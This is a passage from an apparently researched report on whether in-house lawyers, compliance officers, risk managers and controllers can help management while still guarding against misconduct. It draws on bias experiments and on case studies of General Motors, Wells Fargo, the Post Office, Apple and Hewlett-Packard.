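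In earlier experiments with this case, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice the defendants'. This time the plaintiffs guessed about $22,000 more than the defendants on average, a big gap for a case in which the judge had awarded only $30,560. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle within half an hour, although the delay cost both sides legal fees.

Babcock and colleagues asked other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before they guessed. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell to less than $5,000, and only one of the 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had no effect, and they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

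Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded that people on different sides evaluate the same information selectively. This result appears robust. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) used a computer laboratory to repeat a 1995 experiment by Babcock and Loewenstein's research group, and their results largely matched the original.

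These students played the parties to the dispute, who stood to win or lose money. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, instead tested law students in the role of lawyers. Over six semesters of a company law course, 391 students held mock Supreme Court hearings in a real insider-trading case. Each group of three usually had a lawyer for the government, a lawyer for the defendant and a judge, and Spamann assigned the roles essentially at random.

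After the hearing, 50% of the students representing the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those representing the defendants and 40% of the judges. Most of the students had learned their role less than an hour earlier. In all six semesters, the government's lawyers were more likely than the defendants' lawyers to predict a government win.

In the last two semesters, Spamann reminded half of the students that their job as advocates was over and asked for their opinion as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a lawyer who tells herself to be objective may not become much more objective. But Spamann pointed out that a 30-point gap could arise even if 70% of the students had no bias.

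### Auditors and agents

An in-house lawyer spends much of her time judging whether something is acceptable, which is more like auditing than arguing in court. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Half imagined working for the company whose accounts they were checking, and half for an investor considering buying into it.

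Participants working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. This difference is statistically significant but modest, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how favourably they valued items in the accounts. However, the participants had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and their consent forms had "Auditor independence and bias" in the title.

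In two further experiments, members of the public and students acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising their clients, the agents estimated what the company was worth, and they earned extra money if they came close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents probably believed their own estimates, since they were rewarded for accuracy and their clients would never see the figures.

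Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a fixed fee, some got more if their client did well, and some relied on the client for future business. This made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates, but it did affect their advice. About half of the agents in the first two groups simply endorsed their client's valuation, compared with 17% of those hoping for more business. Most agents in this last group suggested changes, and two thirds of their suggestions were for a selling client to ask for even more or a buying client to offer even less. An agent who wants to be hired again may push the client's position further instead of just agreeing with it.

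The other experiment varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The private estimates were again biased, with no significant difference between the groups. The agents knew they were biased but not by how much. The sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by about $1.1 million, but those estimates were about $2.4 million above the experts'.

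If working for one side is enough to bias a lawyer's judgement, then paying a general counsel a fixed salary, or keeping her out of lunches with the sales chief, wouldn't make her neutral. Outside lawyers would have the same problem. However, the study had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, or role and closeness, and they earned only a few dollars. Being paid millions in shares, or having lunch with the sales chief for ten years, might well make a lawyer more biased.

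Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) tested the idea on a larger scale in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, with ten experiments and 3,104 people. An incentive to argue for one side was enough to change people's beliefs about character, guilt and punishment, even when they were also paid to form true beliefs. The effect also appeared in professional lawyers, who learn in training that they can argue for a client without changing their own beliefs.

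Langevoort warned in 2019 that laboratory experiments are not a good way to find out how often wrongdoers know what they are doing. The experiments show that people can be sincere and still lean towards their client, but not that most helpful lawyers are sincere. A lawyer who mentions a reservation and deliberately doesn't press it, for example, knows she has one.

Sincere bias is a particular problem for a lawyer who refuses only on large matters, because she has to judge which matters are large. If her judgement favours the company, she will see the distributor as a small matter and let it pass without feeling that she has compromised.

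Listing the weaknesses in their own case worked well for the business students. The general counsel could do something similar by writing down, before she speaks to the sales chief, what a prosecutor would say about the distributor's commission. None of these experiments tested this on in-house lawyers, and Spamann noted that lawyers routinely weigh arguments for both sides, which hadn't protected the law students from bias.

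## How do compliance officers gain influence, and at what cost?

A general counsel who objects to a bribe can remind the sales chief that lawyers might lose their licence to practise over it. A compliance officer usually can't make that argument, because her job doesn't require a licence. Her profession is also young. *The "Right Way"* (Sampson, 2016) describes two years of fieldwork at its conferences and training courses. Most business schools didn't teach compliance, so officers learned it on the job or from short courses. Their associations issue certificates, which look good on a résumé but don't stop a company from replacing a certified officer with an uncertified one.

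The vast majority of the compliance officers Sampson met were lawyers who had worked inside the company, so what they lacked was mostly the authority of the lawyer's position. Most were also women under 45, and they had to assert themselves with older men in engineering, finance and sales.

Compliance officers' successes are also hard to see. Niki den Nieuwenboer, who studies ethics at work, said in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) that "the absence of scandal is your success". Suppose the compliance officer at the software company had made the sales staff check who owns every distributor, so the official's brother never asked for 12%. The company would have a record of what the checks cost but not of the bribe they prevented. If the finance chief then halved the compliance officer's budget, he might see no harm for years.

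### Doubts inside the company

Linda Treviño and three colleagues interviewed 40 ethics and compliance officers for *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014). Companies had hired most of them to help respond to outside criticism or pressure. But the officers struggled for legitimacy inside the company, where colleagues doubted whether their job was useful or proper.

Some of these doubts sound reasonable. Den Nieuwenboer told Diepenbrock that business leaders tend to assume "they don't hire crooks", which would leave a compliance officer with little to do. She replied that ethical lapses rarely look like somebody running out of the door with a pile of money, so honest people need help to recognise them. Cherepanova (2018) adds in *Key Challenges for CECOs* that some employees think people learn ethics from their parents, school or religion, and resent a colleague who presumes to teach it. Others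 see the officer as an obstacle to sales.

Hernández-Cuadra had worked in the field for almost twenty years before writing her doctoral thesis, *Ethics and Compliance Programs in a Changing Business Paradigm* (2024). She once warned a consultant that a plan to raise profits by changing the terms of a financial product went against regulators' recommendations. She was told that she wasn't intellectually sophisticated enough.

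Treviño and colleagues found that favourable conditions in a company can reduce these doubts. A recent scandal is probably one such condition. Cherepanova writes that people take ethics for granted when there is no crisis, and some lawyers interviewed by Moorhead and colleagues thought employers in scandal-prone sectors valued their lawyers' independence more. A bigger budget and higher rank presumably help too. But an officer doesn't control when scandals happen and rarely sets her own budget, so she has to win her colleagues over in other ways.

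### Avoiding the "e-word"

Treviño and colleagues call these efforts "legitimacy work". They resemble the way in-house lawyers compete for influence, but compliance officers handle fewer contracts and lawsuits, so they have fewer chances to impress colleagues.

One tactic officers used was to avoid the word "ethics" and talk instead about integrity or business principles and practices. A new name does no harm if the rule behind it stays the same. If the compliance officer renames her "ethics check" on distributors a "partner review", and the sales staff still have to say who owns each distributor, she may get more cooperation without weakening the check.

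The tactic has greater drawbacks when the officer also changes her argument. Sampson found that officers felt they had to sell ethics to management as good business. They pointed to the enormous fines other companies had paid. He also mentions a survey in which companies with ethics programmes made 16% more profit over ten years than companies without them. This is weak evidence that ethics pays, because profitable companies can more easily afford an ethics programme.

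The argument from fines has a different problem, which is that it encourages managers to make the calculation that Heineman said a general counsel may never make. If the sales chief thinks that the commission carries a 5% chance of a $20 million fine, he will put the expected cost at $1 million, which may be less than the profit on a $40 million contract. (Both figures for the fine are invented.) The compliance officer taught him to reason this way, so she is poorly placed to object. The clause on patients' records is even harder for her to oppose, because it is legal abroad and probably profitable. If she has always said that ethics matters because it makes money, she has no argument against the clause.

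Officers may also have lost some standing when they stopped talking about ethics. In *Putting the E back in ethics and compliance*, Penman looks back on more than 30 years in the profession and thinks officers lost influence as companies moved from ethics and values towards legal compliance. She also recalls that early ethics officers reported to the chief executive, whereas many now have several layers of management above them. That loss of rank alone could explain the loss of influence.

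### Counting the people trained

Officers also justified their budgets with numbers, such as how many employees they had trained in a year or how many calls the ethics hotline had received. Den Nieuwenboer pointed out to Diepenbrock that more calls could mean either that the programme is working or that more people are misbehaving.

The number of employees trained is also an ambiguous measure. Hernández-Cuadra knew of a personal assistant who took the compulsory online course for her boss, a top executive. The company would presumably have counted the executive as trained. According to Sampson, software firms now sell systems that check whether employees have read the code of conduct or just clicked through it. But even employees who read it carefully may behave as before.

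Compliance officers may not know which of their measures work. All those interviewed for *There is no quick fix* (2025) thought that preventing misconduct takes a combination of things, and their lists overlapped a good deal with the research. But they said very little about how any of these things changes people's behavior. Without some idea of that, an officer has trouble choosing a better metric than attendance.

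Better numbers exist for Siemens, which had to rebuild its compliance programme after a huge bribery case. In 2014 it received 653 compliance complaints or queries, and 195 of them (about 30%) led to disciplinary action. These figures at least show that reporting had consequences, but they leave out violations that nobody reported.

Training counts are harmless when they are only for show, but they can do damage if the board starts to judge the officer by them. She can raise the completion rate from 94% to 98% by sending reminders, and nobody will dislike her for it. Investigating the distributor would take weeks, annoy the sales chief and improve none of her figures.

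### Riding along with the sales staff

Cherepanova advises officers to go on sales visits, listen to what employees worry about, and show that they understand an idea even when they have to reject it. Following this advice may only make an officer more polite, but it also changes the substance of her work if she learns something on a visit that she can act on, for instance that the sales chief hires local firms because the hospitals take five months to answer an email.

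In *The (Il)legitimacy of Compliance?*, Langevoort discusses Wells Fargo, where bank staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. He argues that groups under heavy sales pressure come to see compliance messages as unfair if the messages ignore that pressure. A compliance officer who has watched the sales staff at work can bring the problem to management and ask for a later deadline or a lower target. Her rule about distributors stays just as strict but becomes easier to follow. If she only sympathized and the target stayed the same, the staff would probably stop appreciating her sympathy after the second or third visit.

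### Threatening and threatened

*Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work* (den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, 2025) examines how personal contact also has drawbacks, using a later set of interviews or perhaps a second analysis of the first set. Den Nieuwenboer's CV (2022) describes what seems to be an earlier version of the paper, also based on 40 officers. If they were the same 40 people, the two studies are less independent than they look.

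Den Nieuwenboer and colleagues found a "dual threat" in compliance work. Employees feel threatened when compliance officers impose ethical expectations on them, and the officers feel threatened in return. For example, an officer who asks about a distributor implies that the sales chief might be dishonest. He may become cold or complain about her, which threatens her because she needs his help.

The officers felt pulled between personal and impersonal ways of dealing with others. For example, the compliance officer could take the sales chief for coffee and tell him she is worried about page 71, or she could send him the form that everybody fills in for a new distributor. Over coffee he may tell her things he would never write on a form. But if she then refuses to approve the commission, it will feel to him like a decision by someone he trusted. With the form, he can blame the rule and she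 doesn't have to accuse him of anything, but he will write down as little as he can.

Hamermesh and Kim disagreed about whether people tell more to a friend or to an enforcer. The compliance officers' experience suggests that one person may need to be both, and that combining the roles is a skill. An officer might have coffee with a colleague first, and make clear then that the form will follow regardless. This resembles the "corporate Miranda warning" that lawyers give, but is much friendlier.

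Some compliance officers keep their distance from colleagues even in small matters. Sampson heard an officer at a travel company say that she could never accept a free trip, although her colleagues took several a year for work. Joining them on the trips might have brought her closer to them, but she would have felt compromised.

Den Nieuwenboer and colleagues also found that handling these tensions helped officers grow ethically and in their sense of who they were. This is more hopeful than Langevoort's slippery slope, in which experience makes people accept more and more. The interviews can't show which is more common, because an officer whose standards had slipped would probably also say she had matured, and one who found the job unbearable might have left before the interviews.

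### Tools at two banks

Compliance officers could also gain influence by making something managers want to use. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. Risk managers estimate how much a bank could lose, for example if borrowers don't repay. They face much the same choice between helping and objecting as compliance officers do.

Mikes, Hall and Millo's *How experts gain influence* compares risk managers at two banks, given the pseudonyms Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own field. Saxon's group was strong in four skills: trailblazing, toolmaking, teamwork and translation. Anglo's group was strong in only some of them.

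*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) focuses on toolmaking, meaning how risk managers adopted, used and reshaped tools. Hall and colleagues describe experts within a company competing for decision makers' attention, as if in a market. Earlier accounting research had explained experts' success in this competition by their formal position or personal connections. Hall and colleagues argue that tools are central as well.

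Tools can give influence to compliance officers who have neither high rank nor a talent for building informal relationships. Colleagues can also use a tool when the officer is unavailable. Suppose the officer builds a questionnaire that gives each distributor a risk score from 0 to 100, and any score over 60 triggers a check of who owns the firm. A saleswoman in another time zone can use it on a Sunday, months before there is a contract. A distributor linked to the official's brother might score 85, which would trigger the check.

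Whether the officer keeps her power to object depends on who can change the tool. If she sets the threshold and revises the questions, she still decides which distributors get a closer look. But if the sales department takes over the questionnaire because it is useful, the sales chief can raise the threshold to 90, and the brother's firm will pass with an official-looking score. His staff may also learn which answers keep the score low. She could prevent this by making the tool too complicated for anyone else to operate, but then hardly anyone would use it.

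The risk managers at Saxon influenced decisions, but they may not have stopped bad ones. A bank could consult its risk managers constantly and still take too much risk, possibly with their help. And with only two banks to compare, the difference between them might come from something other than skills or tools, such as a chief executive who happened to like numbers.

Helpful risk managers also differ in how much they trust numbers. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes drew on surveys and over fifty interviews at fifteen major banks, and found eight chief risk officers who were highly involved in strategy. Those sceptical of numbers had become strategic advisers with an expert voice in key business decisions. Others were more enthusiastic about numbers and interpreted the job of business partner differently. A sceptic can say that a score of 55 looks wrong to her, which is harder for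 someone whose standing depends on the score.

*Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) examines seven cases in which a risk function got managers to discuss their risks in depth. It calls these discussions "intrusive" because people and organisations have strong biases against thinking hard about what could go wrong. In such a meeting, the risk manager helps by asking unwelcome questions. She doesn't have to earn goodwill first and then lose some of it by objecting, since everybody came to hear objections.

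### Controllers with two bosses

Business-unit controllers, the accountants responsible for the books of one part of a company, provide a better test of whether helping weakens guarding. Rouwelaar, Bots and De Loo (2017) describe two roles for them that closely resemble partner and guardian. A controller helps the unit's managers find profitable strategies, and she is also responsible for accurate reports and sound internal controls. She often sits on the unit's management team. In the software company, she might help the sales chief price the hospital contract and then have to tell headquarters what the $4.8 million commission was for.

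Controllers may not report more honestly when headquarters tells them to put the guardian role first. Maas and Matějka (2009), in *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, doubted that they would after interviewing people in the field, so they surveyed 134 controllers. Controllers whose jobs put more emphasis on their duty to headquarters reported more role conflict (people made incompatible demands on them) and more role ambiguity (they were unsure what others expected). Both were related to more misreporting in the unit.

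Maas and Matějka's explanation is that conflict and ambiguity can make a controller more tolerant of misreporting. This is plausible, since whatever headquarters orders, she still needs the unit's managers to give her figures and explain them. If they start to treat her as a spy, she may let a few doubtful numbers pass to keep the peace.

The survey supports this explanation only in part. Headquarters may emphasise the guardian role because a unit has already misreported. Closer supervision might also deter some managers from misreporting even as it makes the controller's job harder, and the deterrence could be the larger effect. The results therefore don't show that companies should stop asking controllers to guard, but they suggest that changing a controller's instructions is risky if she remains just as dependent on the people she reports on.

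### The ice cream budget

*Why Business Unit Controllers Create Budget Slack* (Hartmann and Maas, 2010) reports an experiment with 136 management accountants on what happens when a controller has helped make a business unit's decisions. Budget slack is the gap between what managers expect to achieve and the easier target they propose to headquarters.

Hartmann (2014), in *Finance*, describes a case that appears to come from this experiment. Splash, a maker of soft drinks and ice cream, is about to miss its target for return on investment (profit as a percentage of the money invested). The general manager and the controller, Wouter Simons, both believe Splash can make 13.5% next year. The manager asks Simons to propose 11%, because he doesn't want to miss the target twice in a row and thinks his team deserves its bonus. Simons can get to 11% only by making unrealistic estimates of sales and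 costs. If Splash had €100 million invested in it, these estimates would hide €2.5 million of expected profit.

The accountants judged how likely Simons was to go along with this, knowing that headquarters had almost no chance of finding out. In some versions of the case he had been heavily involved in the unit's strategic decisions, and in some the manager put more pressure on him. The accountants also took a test of Machiavellianism, usually understood as a readiness to manipulate others for one's own benefit. Hartmann describes it here as an inclination to give in to powerful people.

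Involvement had opposite effects on different people. Accountants who scored high on Machiavellianism were more likely to give in to pressure when they had been involved in decisions. Those who scored low were less likely to give in when they had been involved. Some invented numbers show how easily a researcher could miss this:

| Chance of giving in to pressure (invented) | Not involved in decisions | Involved in decisions |
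|---|---|---|
| High Machiavellianism | 50% | 65% |
| Low Machiavellianism | 40% | 25% |
| Average, if the groups are equally large | 45% | 45% |

Involvement made some controllers more compliant and others more resistant, so the average alone would suggest that it makes no difference. *Why business unit controllers bias accounting figures* (2009), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that involvement and social pressure were neither necessary nor sufficient for a controller to bias the figures. Hartmann's 2014 article leaves a gloomier impression because it mentions only the controllers who became more compliant.

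It is less clear why involvement would strengthen anyone. Perhaps a scrupulous controller who helped plan the move into ice cream knows that 13.5% is realistic and feels entitled to argue about it, while a colleague who only receives the final figures may be less sure. If so, the access argument holds, but only for people who want to use what they know. A controller who mainly wants to please the powerful can use the same knowledge to make 11% look convincing.

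The experiment has obvious limits. Reading about Simons for a few minutes is very different from working beside his manager for three years, and padding a budget is a milder offence than paying a bribe. Hartmann and Maas also measured personality instead of assigning it, so a related trait could explain the result.

Hiring only nice people may not solve the problem. According to Erasmus University's *How the brain's sensitivity for emotions causes accounting fraud*, Hartmann later studied the brain activity of internal accountants and found that some were more vulnerable to pressure from self-interested managers. The title suggests the cause is their sensitivity to emotions, which presumably also makes a compliance officer pleasant to work with. A controller could therefore give in because she is calculating or because she hates to see her manager upset.

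### Help that leaves room to refuse

Simons is in a bad position mainly because the help his manager wants would require him to invent the estimates himself and present them to headquarters as his professional judgement. He could then hardly object to the budget without exposing his own part in it.

The compliance officer can avoid this position with the hospital contract. She could promise to check any distributor within 48 hours, which would help a sales chief with a Friday deadline. She might also find him a different local firm with known owners. In both cases he gets his contract sooner, and she can still reject the official's brother. But if she helps him write a justification for the 12%, she will later be reviewing her own work. An officer who has told the board that her programme pays for itself faces a milder version of the same problem when the right decision will lose money.

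Only the controller experiment comes close to measuring whether helpers give in, and it suggests that sharing in decisions is dangerous for some people and good for others. The interviews and the bank study describe how people gain influence but contain little about how often anyone used it to stop something. The case for fast checks and for keeping control of the questionnaire therefore rests more on reasoning than on results. A company could easily test it by counting how many distributors the compliance officer turned down in a year and how many of those the sales chief hired anyway.

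## What part did the partner role play in known corporate failures?

Companies seldom let outsiders read what their lawyers told their managers. After a disaster they may have to, because directors order an inquiry or a regulator demands the documents. Most detailed evidence about the guardian role therefore comes from companies where it failed.

A lawyer who was too keen to help is only one possible cause of these failures. Managers may have kept the lawyer out of the decision, the facts may have been scattered among people who never shared them, or the lawyer may have been dishonest. To tell these causes apart, it helps to ask what the lawyer knew, how close she was to the decision, what she stood to lose by objecting and who else she could have gone to.

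### General Motors

General Motors' faulty ignition switch could slip out of position if it was jostled or weighed down by other keys. The engine could then cut out and the airbags might not work (ABA Journal, *GM cites 'pattern of incompetence,' fires 15 including legal execs*). The company hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long. His 325-page report described missteps by employees and officials over 11 years, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

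The company's lawyers knew of the fatal airbag failures but hadn't connected them with the ignition switch. They also knew of warnings that the company might have to pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. A lawyer can recognize that such a warning is serious without understanding the switch.

The lawyers worked closely on the lawsuits but not on the engineering. According to Jotwell, some of them asked why there had been no recall, and accepted the answer that the engineering department was "acutely aware" of the problem and doing everything it could. Valukas criticised them for failing to bring urgency to the investigation, but didn't accuse them of a cover-up.

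GM's lawyers had some reason to rely on the engineers. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee that included engineers from different vehicle systems, who were supposed to recognise when a problem in one part affected another. The lawyers sat on other committees, whose main job was to estimate what claims were worth. Members of those committees disagreed about whether they should also look for trends that pointed to a safety problem.

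ACC Docket, the magazine of the in-house lawyers' association, doubts that Valukas proved there was a trend or that the lawyers could have seen it. The magazine is defending its own readers, but the objection is fair. Picking the relevant crashes out of the files is easier for an investigator who already knows about the switch than it was for the lawyers, who had to find them among all the other claims.

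It is unclear what the lawyers stood to lose by pressing harder. Asking about a recall doesn't seem to have hurt them. Keeping quiet turned out to be dangerous too, since the company dismissed 15 employees, including legal executives, after the report.

They could easily have gone to their own boss, the general counsel Michael Millikin. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* quotes the chairman as saying Valukas had confirmed that Millikin did not know about the problem. At General Electric, Heineman expected lawyers in the divisions to report serious concerns to him, including ethical ones, and considered repeated failure to do so a reason to fire them. He never fired anyone for it, but he occasionally cut a lawyer's pay.

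The company's remedy suggests it thought its lawyers had been too far from the business. Millikin told the Senate that he had reorganised the legal staff to share information and spot trends, and had made a senior lawyer the chief legal adviser to the head of vehicle safety (*Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*, 2014). This would be an odd remedy if the lawyers had failed because they were too friendly with managers, as Kim suggested. But the new adviser also reported directly to Millikin, which should help whether the lawyers had been too distant or too friendly.

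This account of the case depends heavily on Valukas, whose law firm already worked for General Motors. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accused him of constructing a corporate defence and leaving out material showing that top management regarded engine stalling as a safety defect. If so, top managers knew more than his report implies, and the problem wasn't only that information failed to reach them.

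Even by Valukas's account, poor communication doesn't explain everything, because the lawyers had received the warnings about punitive damages. They may have trusted the engineers because they wanted to be good colleagues, or because the engineers knew more about cars.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran its branches, set sales goals that many employees couldn't meet honestly, and some opened accounts for customers without asking them. The bank's independent directors investigated with the help of a law firm, which held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) traced the misconduct to the sales culture and the pressure on staff.

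The case is useful because four of the bank's guardians had different positions:

| Guardian | Job | Answered to |
|---|---|---|
| James Strother | General counsel | The chief executive |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Risk officer for the Community Bank | Carrie Tolstedt, head of the Community Bank |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | A committee of the board, and the chief executive for administration |
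| Paul McLinko | Head of audits of the Community Bank | Julian |

Strother had plenty of warning, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks. Its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020) quotes an employee who told him and Tolstedt in 2010 that sales targets had reached the point where staff had to cheat. In 2012 another employee complained to both of them about goals at "the 'must cheat to achieve' level". This employee saw upper management as the root of the problem, and so wasn't asking for an investigation of one branch. In 2013 a customer wrote to Strother that what had happened was a form of identity theft.

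So if the OCC's account is right, Strother had the information. He also sat on the committee of top executives with Tolstedt and Julian. The letters alone can't show whether he ignored them, passed them on or trusted someone else to deal with them.

The directors' report suggests that the legal, risk and audit departments were partly shut out. The bank encouraged the heads of its businesses to act like owners, and Tolstedt resisted scrutiny from outside her division. These guardians also deferred to her. They dealt with problems one at a time and, like the lawyers at General Motors, did not see the pattern across many cases. For example, the bank would dismiss an employee for inventing an account without asking what had driven the employee to do it.

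The bank could have found the pattern in its account data before the scandal. Customers put more than a trivial sum into about 90% of their new accounts in 2005, but into less than 80% by 2012. An unused account may have been one the customer never wanted. Consultants calculated these shares for the directors after the scandal, but the OCC said that everything it had learned had been available to the bank's executives long before.

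Russ Anderson is the best example of a guardian close to the business. The directors found that she and Tolstedt had withheld from the board the number of employees dismissed for sales violations. The board learned the figure, about 5,300, only in September 2016. The directors thought the two had probably done this because they wanted to fix the problem in their own way, not because they wanted to encourage misconduct. This is what we would expect from the dependence argument, since a guardian who sees the problem as her boss's to solve may think that telling the board would only get in the way.

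The OCC also made a more serious accusation, that she misled its examiners in 2015 by telling them that nobody lost their job for missing a sales goal. If the accusation is true, she was dishonest with the regulator as well as too close to Tolstedt.

Russ Anderson denied the OCC's allegations. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she said that Wells Fargo was no different from other banks, and that 5,300 dismissals over five years was less than one per branch per year. Her arithmetic is right for 6,000 branches, but the figure includes only employees the bank caught, and American Banker notes that executives had taken steps that reduced the number flagged.

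She also said she got the job after telling her boss at the time, John Stumpf, that he should hire someone to manage the risk of disruptions such as natural disasters and cyberattacks. Two days later, he gave the work to her. He had already asked her to improve relations with the OCC, and she said the regulators became very happy with the bank. She had made herself useful to management, as defenders of the partner role advise. According to the official accounts, she then used her position to keep bad news from the people above her.

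All of the guardians had a financial reason not to stop the unwanted accounts. The accounts raised the number of products the bank sold per household, a figure it advertised to investors. The OCC said that this lifted the share price and that every executive it charged had profited. Russ Anderson was in a particularly poor position to act as a guardian because she also depended on Tolstedt, who, according to the directors, didn't like to be challenged.

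But the OCC also charged Julian, who could go straight to a committee of the board. It accused him of failing to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and of failing to raise it adequately. Access to the board evidently doesn't ensure that an auditor finds or reports the problem.

### How the Wells Fargo cases ended

The OCC's cases against the four have since ended, mostly for far less money than it originally demanded:

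| Guardian | Penalty the OCC first assessed (2020) | Penalty it ordered (January 2025) | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strother | $5 million | Had already settled | $3.5 million |
| Russ Anderson | $5 million | $10 million | None |
| Julian | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The January 2025 orders followed a 38-day hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the regulatory system rather than the ordinary courts. The OCC (2025) concluded that McLinko had "failed to maintain professional independence from the Community Bank". This is the most direct official finding that closeness weakened one of the guardians.

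McLinko and Julian appealed to a federal court, and the OCC settled with both in April. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that neither admitted the allegations and that McLinko's lawyer said his client had done nothing wrong. Russ Anderson signed a settlement in November 2025. RegReport's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct case* (2025) reports that it essentially replaced the January order. The settlement also lifted her ban from banking, though she would have to show it to any bank that hired her.

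The two sides explain the small penalties differently. Russ Anderson's lawyers said that the OCC had finally understood its case never had merit. An OCC spokesperson said that each of the agency's actions was warranted, and pointed out that Russ Anderson had lost millions of dollars in pay. The judge, Chris McNeil, who had since retired, guessed that the OCC expected to lose on appeal, at a time when the courts were limiting the powers of judges like him. If he was right, the settlements reflect doubts about the procedure as much as doubts about the evidence.

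No appeals court has ruled on whether McLinko was too close to the people he audited. The evidence about Russ Anderson is somewhat stronger, because the directors criticised her separately from the OCC. But the directors were explaining why they hadn't known about the dismissals, so they had an interest in finding that someone had kept the number from them.

### The Post Office

The British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran them responsible. *Two solicitors linked to Post Office scandal charged with misconduct* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that more than 900 of them were wrongly prosecuted.

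The public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system hasn't yet published its findings on the lawyers. It has heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covered the harm to victims and their compensation. A year later, the chair said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that he would publish the remaining five volumes together, and that they were still some months away. He first has to warn the people he intends to criticise and consider their replies.

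His one general conclusion, quoted in The Independent, is that a number of senior and less senior employees "knew or, at the very least should have known" that the original version of Horizon was capable of error. The difference matters when judging a guardian, because a lawyer who knew and let a prosecution continue was dishonest or afraid, while one who only should have known may have been careless, badly informed or too ready to trust her colleagues.

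The action against the Post Office's former general counsel doesn't answer this question either. In June 2026 the solicitors' regulator referred Jane MacLeod, general counsel from 2015 to 2019, to a disciplinary tribunal. It said the case concerned conduct after the main events of the scandal. The inquiry had wanted to ask her which internal documents the Post Office disclosed and how she advised it to defend itself. The police are also investigating, and NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* lists reports from late November 2026 that they were focusing on 15 suspects.

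The Post Office case isn't yet evidence for or against the partner role. Some of the Post Office's lawyers may have wanted to please its managers, but the official findings so far don't establish what any particular lawyer knew, who kept information from whom, or what consequences a lawyer would have faced for objecting.

### Apple and Hewlett-Packard

The case of Apple's former general counsel, Nancy Heinen, is simpler. She was involved in backdating stock options, which means falsely recording that the company granted them on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. If the price was $12 in January and is $20 today, an option granted today but dated to January lets the holder buy a $20 share for $12.

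*Independent or Informed?* (Aier, Hopkins and Shirley) reports that Heinen falsified documents and misled the board to hide the backdating of options for herself and other executives. She agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle the SEC's case and accepted a temporary ban on serving as an officer or director of a listed company.

On this account, Heinen knew what was happening because she took part in it, and objecting would have cost her some of her own gain. She could also have gone to the board, since she was its corporate secretary, the officer who prepares its meetings and supplies it with information. Her position gave her the opportunity to mislead the directors, but her own gain is enough to explain why she did it, and a lawyer who kept her distance from managers could have had the same motive.

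Heineman's account of Hewlett-Packard in 2006 fits the partner role better. Investigators trying to find out who was leaking information from the company's board used pretexting, which means getting someone's private records by impersonating them. Heineman wrote that the general counsel had come across the matter many times but was "incurious" about whether it was legal. She apparently had no options to protect, and managers hadn't shut her out. She may have preferred not to ask a question that would have held up an investigation the company wanted, though Heineman was judging her from outside.

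### Would more distance have helped?

Keeping guardians away from managers would prevent some of these failures and make others worse:

| Why the guardian failed | Example | Likely effect of more distance from managers |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness: she knew but deferred to managers | Russ Anderson, according to the directors | She might have told the board sooner |
| Exclusion: managers kept her out | Wells Fargo's central legal and risk departments, in part | They would have known even less |
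| Poor flow of information: nobody put the facts together | General Motors' lawyers, according to Valukas | Little, or they would have asked the engineers even less |
| Dishonesty: she wanted the gain herself | Heinen, according to Aier and colleagues | Little, unless somebody else checked her work |

The causes can also reinforce each other. Tolstedt could shut out the central departments partly because her own risk officer, Russ Anderson, saw more than they did but didn't report it to anyone above Tolstedt. Someone in the legal department would have experienced this as exclusion, but it also depended on Russ Anderson's closeness to Tolstedt.

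Closeness therefore seems to have mattered most at Wells Fargo and perhaps at Hewlett-Packard. It may have contributed at General Motors, is an open question at the Post Office and was nearly irrelevant at Apple. According to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Backstory*, Heineman concluded more broadly from a similar list of scandals that inside lawyers had been too eager to please and had "failed miserably as guardians". The official accounts support this for some of the people involved.

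### When a guardian succeeds

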